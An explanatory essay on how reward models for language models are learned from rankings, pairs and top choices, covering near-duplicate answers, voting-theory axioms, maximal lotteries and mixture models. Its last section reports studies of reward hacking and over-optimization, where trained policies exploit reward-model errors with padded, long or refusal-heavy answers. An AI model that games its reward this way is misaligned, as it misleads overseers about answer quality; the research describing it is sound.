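Long answers usually have more possible wordings than short ones. If ten words in a text each have one acceptable synonym, the text has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short joke with ten wordings to a long joke with 1,024. Inclusive learning would still give the long joke almost 99% of the probability. Xu and colleagues point out that these methods could favour longer answers even when most people prefer short ones. Raters' own preference for long answers is a separate cause of long-winded models, and it can affect any training method.

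Standard RLHF with pairs avoids this error because training with a KL penalty only rescales the frozen copy's probabilities. If the frozen copy writes each joke half the time, the number of wordings doesn't change either joke's total probability. With β equal to 1 and a worth ratio of 3/2, the trained policy writes the forecast joke 60% of the time, whether the cloud joke has ten wordings or ten thousand. DPO aims for the same policy, so it also avoids the error when the fit succeeds.

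*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the softmax policy from a form of IIA and several other axioms, but Pitis considers IIA compelling only when an agent's options are truly independent. A nested logit model would let different wordings of one answer share a nest, and Pitis considers combining such a model with RLHF an open direction.

### Pairs don't reveal which answers are alike

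Pairwise comparison was the safest format in the first example, but it doesn't give developers the information they need to detect near-duplicates. Suppose "dog", "cat" and "feline" are equally popular. Every pair splits evenly, whether people treat "cat" and "feline" as the same answer or as two unrelated ones. The difference appears only when people choose from all three, because "dog" then gets half the votes instead of a third if the other two are duplicates.

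*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for the multinomial probit model, which allows correlated noise. For any such model with three or more answers, infinitely many others give the same probabilities for every pair. But choices of the best of three answers do determine the average scores and the correlations, apart from shifts and changes of scale that never affect a choice.

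The proof for three answers is geometric. Adding the same amount to all three of a rater's impressions doesn't change the ranking, so two numbers are enough to describe them, and each rater can be plotted as a point on a plane. Three lines mark where two of the answers tie, and they cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The raters form a bell-shaped cloud of points. The share of the cloud in each slice determines the cloud's centre and shape, which give the average scores and the correlations.

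For longer lists of answers, overlapping groups of three can be fitted together. A list of n answers contains roughly n³/6 such groups, but Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that a number growing roughly as n² is enough. They also report that their method predicted individual preferences better on several real data sets.

So fitting top-choice data with Plackett-Luce gives misleading results, but the same data are informative if the model allows for correlation. However, the guarantee assumes that raters repeatedly see a fixed set of answers. A language model keeps writing new answers, so a reward model would have to predict from their text which ones people will treat as alike.

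### Copying one joke can change which other joke wins

Even pairs can produce a reversal when people's disagreements are more complicated than two camps. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove this with three groups of raters, each of whom follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In terms of the rain jokes, the worths are:

| Share of raters | Forecast (A) | Umbrella (B) | Cloud (C) |
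|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

When the groups are pooled, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64%, and C beats A 55%. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the fitted scores can only approximate these win rates. When raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores follow the order of the jokes' average win rates, a measure closely related to the Borda count from voting theory. Suppose we now add an exact copy of C.

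| Joke | Average win rate with one C | Average win rate with two Cs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54.5% | 51.4% |
| B | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| C | 45.5% | 47.0% |

A had the highest score before the copy was added. B has it now, because the copy gives B another opponent it usually beats and A another it usually loses to. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed, and C does not have the highest score in either case.

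A scores about 0.12 higher than B before the near-duplicate is added and about 0.10 lower afterwards. These gaps are small, but training with a light KL penalty magnifies them. If β is 0.1 and the frozen reference model writes A and B equally often, the best policy goes from writing A about 3.3 times as often as B to writing B about 2.7 times as often as A.

An added option can reverse the result even if it isn't a copy. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), most people prefer option B to option R, and RLHF trains a policy that almost never chooses R. After a third option, G, is added to the comparisons, RLHF trains a policy that almost always chooses R.

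### Giving near-duplicates less weight

Voting theorists say that a rule is *independent of clones* if copying a candidate can't change the outcome, apart from which copy wins. Procaccia and colleagues adapt this idea to rewards. They represent each answer as a point in a space of features, such as the list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that similar answers lie close together. A learning method is *robust to approximate clones* if the following holds for any set of answers and any tolerance δ, however small:

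- There is some distance ε such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ.
- The scores of the new answer and the one it resembles also differ by no more than δ.

This condition is stricter than the voting condition because every score must stay the same, including the losers' scores. It applies only when the data match the population's true win rates. With few comparisons, a near-duplicate can add useful evidence, in which case the scores should change.

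The usual Bradley-Terry fit fails this test, as the example with two Cs shows. A developer could handle exact copies by merging them before training. Merging all answers closer than some cut-off would not meet the definition, because an answer just inside the cut-off and one just outside it could produce noticeably different scores.

Procaccia and colleagues instead give each answer a weight equal to the fraction of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They multiply each comparison's contribution to the log-likelihood by both answers' weights, so answers in crowded regions count much less than isolated ones.

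For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, with answers at three of its corners. The middle answer gets a weight of 0.25 and the outer two get 0.375 each. Now suppose we add a near-duplicate a tenth of a side away from one of the outer answers. The near-duplicate gets about 0.395 and the answer it nearly duplicates drops to 0.025, for a total of 0.42. The other outer answer drops only slightly, to 0.34, and the middle one to 0.24.

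In the example with three jokes, suppose A, B and C start with weights of 1/3 each. If an exact copy of C is added, each C gets a weight of 1/6. Together the two Cs count as much as one did before, so the weighted win rates are unchanged and A keeps the highest score. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method satisfies their definition, as long as each rater's opinion changes only gradually as an answer moves through the space.

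They also tried it on descriptions of Paris. The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and also played three types of visitor with different tastes, in the same proportions as the three groups above. A second data set also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-duplicates of the food ones. Each set had 1,000 comparisons. The ordinary fit scored romance highest on the first set and art highest on the second. Under the weighted fit, the average scores for the three topics barely changed.

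This case study shows that the reversal can happen with real text and a neural reward model, but the study's design made it likely. The visitors' tastes form a circle, like those of the joke raters, and each prompt told the writer which topic to cover. Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

The weights also depend on what counts as the whole space of answers. The experiment used a high-dimensional cube, much of which may not correspond to any sensible description of Paris. Limiting the space to points near the observed answers still ranked romance first. But a strange answer far from all the others would be assigned a large region and therefore a heavy weight, even though comparisons with it may provide little evidence of which sensible answers people prefer. Texts that are close together in the space also may not be near-duplicates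 to readers; removing the last word of the forecast joke, for example, barely changes the text but ruins the joke.

Procaccia and colleagues also prove a limit that no weighting can overcome, even when there are no copies. Suppose a developer wants each joke's score to be its average score across the population. In one population, everyone prefers the cloud joke to the forecast joke at odds of 2 to 1, a score gap of 0.69. In another, half the people prefer the cloud joke at odds of 1,000 to 1, and the other half prefer the forecast joke at odds of about 2 to 1, so the average gap is about 3.1. The cloud joke wins exactly two thirds of its comparisons in both populations, so a method that uses only the results must give the jokes the same scores in both. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number can make the difference between the true average gaps as large as you like.

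## What does one score per answer measure when people disagree?

A reward model gives each answer a single score for everybody. If raters have the same tastes apart from random noise, the score measures how much they like the answer. If their tastes differ, what the score measures depends on the format of the data and on which other answers the raters saw.

Suppose a developer is training a chatbot to name a favourite colour, and raters compare three answers. Fifty-five percent of them rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other 45% rank them red, green, blue. Blue beats both red and green by 55 to 45, so it is what voting theorists call a *Condorcet winner*, an answer that beats every other one head to head. Here, blue is also the first choice of most raters.

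The table shows the worths that maximum likelihood assigns in each format, scaled to sum to one. The last column shows the share of raters needed in the blue camp for blue to come first.

| Format | Blue | Red | Green | Support blue needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 50% |
| Pairs | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 67% |
| Full ranking | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 69% |

Blue ranked first only when the scores were learned from top choices. With near-duplicates, top choices gave the wrong order and pairs gave the right one, so no format is safest in every case.

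Green causes the reversal, although nobody puts it first. Red beats green every time, while blue beats it only 55% of the time, which raises red's fitted score relative to blue's. If the developer removes green, blue comes first under all three formats. With β at 0.1 and a frozen copy that is equally likely to answer "blue" and "red", the best policy is about 200 times as likely to answer "red" as "blue" when the scores are fitted to all the pairs, but about seven times as likely to answer "blue" as "red" when green is removed.

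No set of scores can reproduce these win rates. Blue beats red and green by the same margin, so red and green would need equal scores, but everyone prefers red to green. The majority preferences contain no cycle, since blue beats red and both beat green. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that preferences can have a consistent order and still fit no single score. It also gives a test that takes three answers at a time. A Bradley-Terry model fits exactly only if the log-odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first always sum to zero.

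### Why the scores follow the Borda count

An answer's *Borda count* is the sum of its shares of wins against each of the other answers. Red scores 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, blue 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 and green 0 + 0.45 = 0.45. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count.

This is because, when the scores maximize the likelihood, each answer's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number. If red's score is higher than blue's, the model gives red a better chance than blue of beating green, and a more than even chance of beating blue. Red's expected number of wins is then higher than blue's, so its actual number is higher too.

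The result has three conditions:

- Raters compare every pair equally often. If nobody ever compared red with green, blue would come first, because the remaining data would show only that it beats both.
- The reward model can give each answer any score.
- There are enough comparisons for the win rates to match those of the population.

A developer who has to give everyone the same answer might reasonably want red as a compromise. Nobody ranks it last, and its average position is 1.55, against 1.90 for blue, which 45% of raters rank last. The stronger objection to red is that its lead depends on green being on the list, so the winner can change when the policy starts producing different losing answers.

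Another possible target is the answer with the highest average value to users. Borda can miss this one too, because it takes little account of how strongly people feel. A rater who desperately wants an answer and one who mildly prefers it both cast one vote for it in each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count amounts to passing each person's liking for an answer through an S-shaped curve before averaging, which flattens very strong likes and dislikes. In their example, low-income students, who are a minority, care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US government aid, but the learned reward gives their interest too little weight. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that the standard fit can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

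*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO's policy follows the Borda count as well. It argues that if one policy must serve different types of user, the best target is their average reward, which can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. A little information about who made each comparison helps, and full feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the best policy.

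### When everyone agrees and the reward doesn't

*Social choice theory*, the mathematical study of voting, judges voting rules by whether they satisfy basic requirements called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
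- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, then it does produce it.

The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second, as the colours show. Ge and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, study *linear* rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. They prove that with such rewards the Bradley-Terry fit fails both axioms, even when raters compare every pair equally often. Almost any other fit that minimises a convex loss (one whose graph curves upwards or is straight) also fails both.

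A linear reward can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose jokes differ only in how many puns they have and how much they rhyme. Eighty percent of raters like puns and 20% dislike them. All the raters slightly prefer jokes that rhyme more, but they care more about puns.

| Joke | Puns | Rhyme | Place for 80% | Place for 20% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three puns, full rhyme | 3 | 1 | 1st | 4th | 1.78 |
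| One pun | 1 | 0 | 2nd | 3rd | 0.79 |
| Slight rhyme | 0 | 0.1 | 3rd | 1st | −0.06 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 4th | 2nd | 0 |

Everyone prefers the slightly rhyming joke to the plain one, but it gets the lower score. Raters split 80 to 20 over puns whether two jokes differ by one pun or by three. A linear reward has to give three puns three times the credit of one, which would predict a much more lopsided vote for the larger difference. The joke with three puns also has the most rhyme, so the fitted reward offsets the extra credit with a negative weight on rhyme (−0.58). That weight also lowers the slightly rhyming joke's score.

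Ge and colleagues first tried replacing individual votes with the majority preference on each pair. This satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but they prove that any linear method that uses only majority preferences sometimes violates Pareto optimality (PO). They then designed a rule, *leximax Copeland subject to PO*, that satisfies both axioms. It builds the ranking from the top and never contradicts a unanimous preference. At each step, it considers the answers that a linear reward could still place next and chooses the one with the most majority wins.

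Training the whole network, instead of only the weights on fixed features, could avoid this particular error, because the network could learn a new feature such as "contains any puns". Its ranking would then be closer to the Borda count and would still put red above blue.

### Using one verdict for each pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why RLHF produced useful chatbots despite these failures. Developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair, so the recorded win rate for a pair is either 0 or 1. An answer's Borda count is then the number of other answers it beat. An answer that beat all the others, called a Condorcet winner, has the most wins and gets the highest score. Xiao and colleagues prove that under this condition the Bradley-Terry fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always finds a Condorcet winner if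 there is one.

However, the theorem is about the winner among the recorded verdicts, which may not be the population's favourite. Suppose everyone prefers red to green, 55% of people prefer blue to red, and 55% prefer blue to green. Three randomly chosen people each judge a different pair. Blue wins both of its contests with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. Red comes first if it beats blue, which has probability 45%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the verdicts form a cycle and all three colours get the same score. Red is therefore more likely to come first than blue, even though blue is the majority's favourite.

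A reward model also doesn't fit each prompt separately. Suppose thousands of prompts ask for a favourite colour in slightly different words, and a different rater judges each one. A network that treats these prompts alike will learn from the pooled judgements, in which blue beats red 55% of the time and red always beats green. Its scores will then rank the colours by Borda count again.

If several people have judged each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing the votes on each pair with one majority verdict before fitting. The scores then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue comes first. With unrestricted scores, this method satisfies both of Ge and colleagues' axioms, and any answer that more than half of raters put first gets the highest score.

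Finding the majority preference takes many more votes when opinion is close. With five raters per pair, the majority verdict between blue and red matches the population's only 59% of the time, and with 101 raters, only about 84%. Majority verdicts also discard the size of the majority, so a 51% win counts the same as a 99% win, and the gaps between scores no longer show how divided people were.

### Choosing by lottery

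One can instead give up scores and look for a policy that does well in direct comparisons. This can be framed as a game in which two players each name an answer and a randomly chosen rater decides which is better. A *maximal lottery* is a way of choosing answers at random that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the other player does. At least one always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so for the colours it picks blue, with or without green.

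The lottery becomes random when majority preferences form a cycle. The three groups of joke raters produced one: the forecast joke beat the umbrella joke by 64% to 36%, the umbrella joke beat the cloud joke by the same margin, and the cloud joke beat the forecast joke by 55% to 45%. With three answers in a cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The forecast and cloud jokes each get about 42%, and the umbrella joke gets 15%. Adding an exact copy of the cloud joke would split its 42% between the two copies and leave the other probabilities unchanged.

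*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* shows that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a policy toward this lottery. The policy plays the game against another policy, which can be a copy of itself, and training makes winning answers more likely. In the simulation described earlier, where adding G to the comparisons reversed the RLHF policy's choice, the answers were colours and the two camps were split 60 to 40. The researchers drew 2,048 comparisons from this population and trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The policy trained by self-play gave blue a probability close to one whether or not green was an option.

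Another test used three equal groups of artificial raters whose preferences formed a cycle. The self-play policy named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF policy always named green. The three colours were equally popular, so chance differences in training led to green. These tests used one prompt, three one-word answers and no human raters, so they confirm the theory but don't show how well the method works on ordinary text.

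Randomising has drawbacks. In the cycle of jokes, a majority would prefer some other joke to whichever one the lottery draws. A user who asks the same question twice may get different answers, which is fine for a joke but a fault in advice about whether two medicines are safe together. The developer also can't score an answer on its own, because this training needs a judge that can compare any two answers.

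The lottery doesn't protect minorities either. The 45% of people who rank blue last get blue every time, and they would still get it if they made up 49%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a policy should instead write answers in proportion to their support. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the policy should write it 60% of the time. With more than two answers, a policy can match every pairwise win rate this way only if a Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, and none does in the colour example.

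### Separate scores for separate groups

A *mixture of Plackett-Luce models* gives each group of raters its own scores. With k groups, the probability of a ranking is

P(ranking) = α₁P₁(ranking) + … + αₖPₖ(ranking),

where α₁ is the first group's share of the population and P₁ is the ordinary Plackett-Luce probability under that group's scores. For the colours, two groups with very strong preferences would reproduce the rankings almost perfectly. The developer could then train one policy for each group, or at least see how divided people are before choosing a compromise.

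The groups are hard to find when nobody has recorded who belongs to which, and anonymous comparisons between pairs of answers are not enough to identify them. If blue beats red 55% of the time, perhaps 55% of people always prefer blue, or perhaps everyone leans slightly towards blue and often changes their mind. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds the possibility that some raters have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. A pair of answers gives one number, its win rate, but a model with two groups has three unknowns: the score gap in each group and the size of one group.

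In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for collecting preferences over three answers instead of two. Raheja and Pochhi state the underlying result in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026): when raters differ, recovering the distribution of their preferences requires rankings of three or more answers, not only pairs.

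Three answers are sometimes still too few. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with four answers and two groups of equal size:

- In the first population, one group ranks the answers A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, A, D, C.
- In the second population, one group ranks them A, B, D, C and the other ranks them B, A, C, D.

Both populations split evenly over A and B, split evenly over C and D, and always put A and B above C and D. Any ranking of three answers is equally common in both. For example, half of each population ranks A, B, C and the other half B, A, C. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and anonymous rankings can show this difference only if they include all four answers. If the developer knew which comparisons came from the same person, comparing A with B and C with D would be enough.

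Li and colleagues adapt a general result from 2016 that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer answers cannot distinguish some mixtures of k groups. Distinguishing mixtures can therefore require rankings of four answers for two groups and eight for four groups. This is compatible with Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' finding that choices among three answers can reveal correlations, because they assumed a single bell-shaped spread of tastes instead of separate groups.

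### How MoPLEx fits the groups

*MoPLEx* is Li and colleagues' method for fitting such a mixture to a language model. Each group gets its own *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model, and an answer's score is the reward implied by DPO. Training alternates between two steps, a standard procedure called expectation-maximization (EM):

1. Estimate how likely each ranking is to have come from each group.
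2. Retrain each group's adapter on all the rankings, giving each one a weight equal to that probability.

For example, suppose there are two groups of equal size. The first gives blue a worth of 4, red 2 and green 1, while the second gives red 4, green 2 and blue 1. The ranking blue, red, green has probability 8/21 in the first group and 2/21 in the second. It is therefore 80% likely to have come from the first group, so it has a weight of 0.8 in training the first adapter and 0.2 in training the second.

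MoPLEx gets longer rankings without paying raters by having the original language model write extra answers and placing them all, unordered, below the ranked ones. Li and colleagues prove that the mixture becomes identifiable if there are at least as many extra answers as groups and the extra answers have different scores in every group. But the proof assumes that the longer rankings follow the mixture model, whereas the software automatically puts the new answers at the bottom. This is usually a reasonable guess. When Li and colleagues scored the new answers with a separate ranking model, over 81% scored below the existing ones and none reached the top two places. Still, no rater has read the new answers, so they add an assumption about people's tastes instead of new evidence.

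Scoring up to 32 answers for every group would be slow, so MoPLEx runs the full calculation on a few of them and estimates the other scores from how the model's output changes with its input. In tests on models with up to 34 billion parameters, the average error was below 5%. The shortcut reduced memory use and running time by up to a factor of three.

Li and colleagues tested the method with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on two data sets. UltraFeedback contains rankings of four answers to each prompt by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and the researchers treated each criterion as a group. Persona contains pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles. The table compares MoPLEx with the best competing method in each case.

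| Measure | Data | MoPLEx | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings assigned to the right group | UltraFeedback | 70.9% | 27.2% |
| Rankings assigned to the right group | Persona | 57.1% | 19.6% |
| Pairs predicted correctly | UltraFeedback | 75.0% | 63.3% |
| Pairs predicted correctly | Persona | 76.4% | 57.7% |

On UltraFeedback, the competing methods for finding groups, which were mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, did little better than guessing among four groups. MoPLEx's prediction accuracy there fell from 75.0% to 65.5% with a single set of scores, to 70.7% without the extra answers, and to 71.6% when it split rankings into pairs, so most of its advantage in prediction came from having separate groups. The version without extra answers still did fairly well, although its rankings of four are shorter than the theory requires for four groups. Under the theory, only some mixtures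 are impossible to tell apart, and UltraFeedback's criteria may be easier to separate than the worst case.

MoPLEx did not help on truthfulness, where it predicted 70.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 72.2% for ordinary DPO and 74.5% for LiPO. The groups in these tests were also known in advance, as either criteria or demographic profiles, but real raters may not fall into a fixed number of groups. Li and colleagues warn that the method could learn false associations between preferences and demographics. Someone also has to decide which group's policy should answer a new user who has not ranked anything.

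### Letting the user choose

One way round that problem is to show the user several answers. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies policies that write k answers and let each user pick a favourite. A policy's success rate is the chance that a random user prefers one of its k answers to a single answer from a rival policy. The best rate that any method can guarantee against every rival is k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for one answer, 2/3 for two and 9/10 for nine.

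The formula comes from a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits one answer, and a random user picks the best. If all the players use the same policy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1), and if that policy is an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching. So when k players using the equilibrium policy supply the k answers on offer and the last player is the rival, the rival wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The rival can always win that often by copying the policy, so a policy that draws its answers independently can't guarantee a win rate above k/(k + 1).

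Drawing more answers from a maximal lottery doesn't have this effect. In the colour example, the lottery always gives "blue", so however many answers the user sees, 45% of people would still prefer a rival that gives "red". In the three-player version of the game, the equilibrium policy gives "blue" 65% and "red" 35% of the time. Two answers drawn from this policy include a user's favourite colour about 74% of the time, compared with 55% for two answers from the lottery. A policy designed to write two different answers could offer both colours and please everybody here, but Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because they fit existing models and can run in parallel.

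The guarantee assumes that users read all the answers and can recognise the one they want, which is easy with two-line jokes but hard with nine long reports. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small additional model could choose for them, based on information about the user and their past interactions. That model would have to learn individual tastes, and its errors would again keep people from getting the answers they prefer. If the developer instead trains on the users' own picks, the data are top choices from lists that the policy wrote, and this format is the most vulnerable to near-duplicates.

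## Does training on rankings make a reward model harder to exploit?

A reward model also makes mistakes that don't come from disagreement among raters. It gives high scores to some answers that no group of raters would like, and training tends to push the policy toward those answers. Past some point, raising the reward further makes the answers worse, which researchers call *over-optimization*.

Selection alone causes part of the problem. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally funny rain jokes, and each score contains a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring joke has an error of about +1.8 on average, or about +3.2 if the policy writes 1,000 jokes.

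Errors like these do little harm here, because the winning joke is as good as the rest. Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is an exploit, such as the word "umbrella" repeated forty times, and the reward model scores it 10 points above everything else. A developer who takes the best of 16 answers will get the exploit about once in 600 prompts, but one who takes the best of 10,000 will get it 63% of the time. Choosing among a few answers can therefore improve quality, even when choosing among thousands usually selects the exploit. Reinforcement learning can act like a very large search, because it makes high-scoring answers more common during training. If the KL penalty has weight β = 1 and all the other answers have equal scores, the best policy under that penalty writes the exploit 69% of the time.

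Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised answers to score highly on the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

The same thing happens with more recent systems. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm, to train Google's small Gemma2-2B model against a reward model that was about 70% accurate on new pairs. After one pass through the prompts, the policy's answers were more than twice as long as before. A language model acting as judge preferred them to the starting model's answers in only 0.1% of comparisons, after adjustment for length.

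In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images and text to decide whether to answer a question or refuse. Their simplest reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. As a 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose, the quality of its answers fell by about one point on a ten-point scale, as judged by a much larger model. The larger model classed 42.6% of the answers as reward hacking. It classed fewer of a 32-billion-parameter model's answers that way (18.3%), but 54.9% of them were still worse than before training. Because these rewards were fixed rules rather than scores learned from people, the experiment gives evidence about what optimization does to a poor reward but doesn't show how poor learned rewards usually are.

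### Answers that nobody ranked

The ranking loss is computed only from the scores of ranked answers, so the scores of unranked answers still depend on how the network generalises.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for each mention of an umbrella, and every joke in the training data mentions umbrellas at most once. This rule may fit the rankings well. But it would add 20 points to a joke with forty mentions, and no ranking of the existing jokes can correct that, because none of them shows how mentions after the first affect people's preferences.

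Longer lists do help in one respect, by showing raters more answers. With the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reward data, raters would see 66,000 answers in pairs or 297,000 in rankings of nine. If one answer in 10,000 is an exploit, that means about 7 exploits in the pairs and 30 in the rankings. Raters would put most of them last, and the reward model could learn from that. An exploit that the original policy writes once in a billion answers would probably appear in neither data set, although training the policy could still make it common later. Ranking new answers from the partly trained policy would be more likely to catch it.

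Rankings also don't stop scores from becoming extreme. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how reward models trained on pairs lose accuracy on new prompts and on answers from language models that did not supply the training data. They trace the problem to the network's last layer, which represents each text as a vector, or list of numbers. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers, so texts with unusually large vectors can get extreme scores. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages this because it keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers grows.

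The Plackett-Luce loss for longer rankings also keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow, so switching to rankings would not remove the pressure to widen them. Hong and colleagues instead add a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero, which limits extreme scores. In one test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty made the trained policy's answers 40% shorter and raised its win rate by 7%.

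### Near-certain preferences

Scores can be unreliable even for answers that raters did compare. Suppose raters prefer the forecast joke (A) to the umbrella joke (B) 99% of the time, but prefer B to the cloud joke (C) only 1% of the time. Nobody has compared A with C. The Bradley-Terry model calculates the odds that A beats C by multiplying the odds that A beats B (99 to 1) by the odds that B beats C (1 to 99). The result is even odds, so the model predicts that A beats C 50% of the time.

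If A's win rate over B is really 99.5%, its odds are 199 to 1, and the predicted win rate of A over C rises to about 67%. A change of half a percentage point in one preference has moved another by 17 points. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give the general formula. If p is the probability that A beats B and q is the probability that B beats C, then

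P(A over C) = 1/(1 + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)).

Measuring a win rate near 99% with a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point takes about 1,600 judgments of the same pair of answers, and developers usually collect only one. Policy training could exploit the resulting errors, because it raises the probability of answers whose reward has been overestimated.

Xu and Kankanhalli call a prediction *M-sensitive* to a preference if it changes more than M times as fast as that preference does. In the Bradley-Terry model, this requires one of the two known preferences, p and q, to be close to 0 and the other close to 1. For a prediction to be 10-sensitive to p, q must be below 1/11 (about 9%) with p high enough, or above 10/11 with p low enough. By their formula, if all combinations of p and q were equally common, 7.4% of predictions would be 2-sensitive to p, and 0.3% would be 10-sensitive.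 Every pairwise model that depends smoothly on score gaps, including Thurstone's, has some sensitivity of this kind.

They tested the effect by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In one version of the data, dogs were preferred to cats in 99% of comparisons and were never compared with birds. They varied the preference for cats over birds from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. By the formula, the first step alone should raise the preference for dogs over birds from 0 to 84%. The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 100% after small changes in the data, although some swings occurred outside the predicted range.

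### The conditions for longer rankings

For the Plackett-Luce model, Xu and Kankanhalli ask how much the probability of one complete ranking changes when the probabilities of other complete rankings change. Take two answers u and v, with u above v in the ranking of interest. Now consider a ranking that lists all the other answers first and ends with u, then v. Let a be its probability, and let b be the probability of the same list with u and v swapped. The ranking of interest is M-sensitive to a when both of these hold:

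- a is below h/(4gM).
- b lies between (h − 2gMa − √(h(h − 4gMa)))/(2M) and (h − 2gMa + √(h(h − 4gMa)))/(2M).

Here g is 1 plus the ratio of the total worth of the answers ranked below u, excluding v, to u's worth, and h is the product of the probabilities of all the picks in the ranking except u. Since g is above 1 and h is below 1, a must be under 2.5% and b under 10% when M is 10. Sensitivity to b has a matching pair of conditions.

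Xu and Kankanhalli prove that, for every M above 1, these conditions cover a smaller range of probabilities than the Bradley-Terry conditions. The range shrinks further as the ranking gets longer, because g rises and h falls. They conclude that longer rankings may make preference models more robust, but that the data is more expensive.

The theorem supports rankings less than it seems to, because it measures sensitivity to the probabilities of whole rankings, not to the win rates of pairs. In the example above, the worths of A, B and C are 99, 1 and 99, so the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking A, C, B is 49%. If A's win rate over B rises to 99.5%, that probability rises to 66%, almost as large a jump as before. Plackett-Luce also uses the same formula as Bradley-Terry to predict how often A beats C, whatever the format of the data.

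The practical advantage of a ranking is that a rater who orders A, B and C compares A with C directly, so the prediction for that pair no longer depends only on how each compares with B. This doesn't help with answers that never appear in the same list. The experiment used only pairs, so it didn't test this advantage.

### Rank as the reward

A developer can leave the reward model alone and change how training uses its scores. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024, has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. PPO needs a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead:

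advantage = (answer's reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes four answers with scores of 50, 3, 2 and 1, and the 50 belongs to an exploit. The mean is 14 and the standard deviation is 20.8. A developer could instead use only the order of the scores. With m answers, the answer in place k gets 1 − 2(k − 1)/(m − 1), which runs from 1 for first place to −1 for last.

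| Answer | Score | Standardised score | Value from rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 50 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Good joke | 3 | −0.53 | 1/3 |
| Average joke | 2 | −0.58 | −1/3 |
| Poor joke | 1 | −0.63 | −1 |

The exploit pushes the standardised scores of the three real jokes close together, so training discourages the good joke almost as strongly as the poor one. Using ranks instead restores the difference between them. GRPO would normally standardise the rank values too, which gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same advantages as scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The exploit then counts as only slightly better than the good joke, but it still ranks first, so training makes it more likely.

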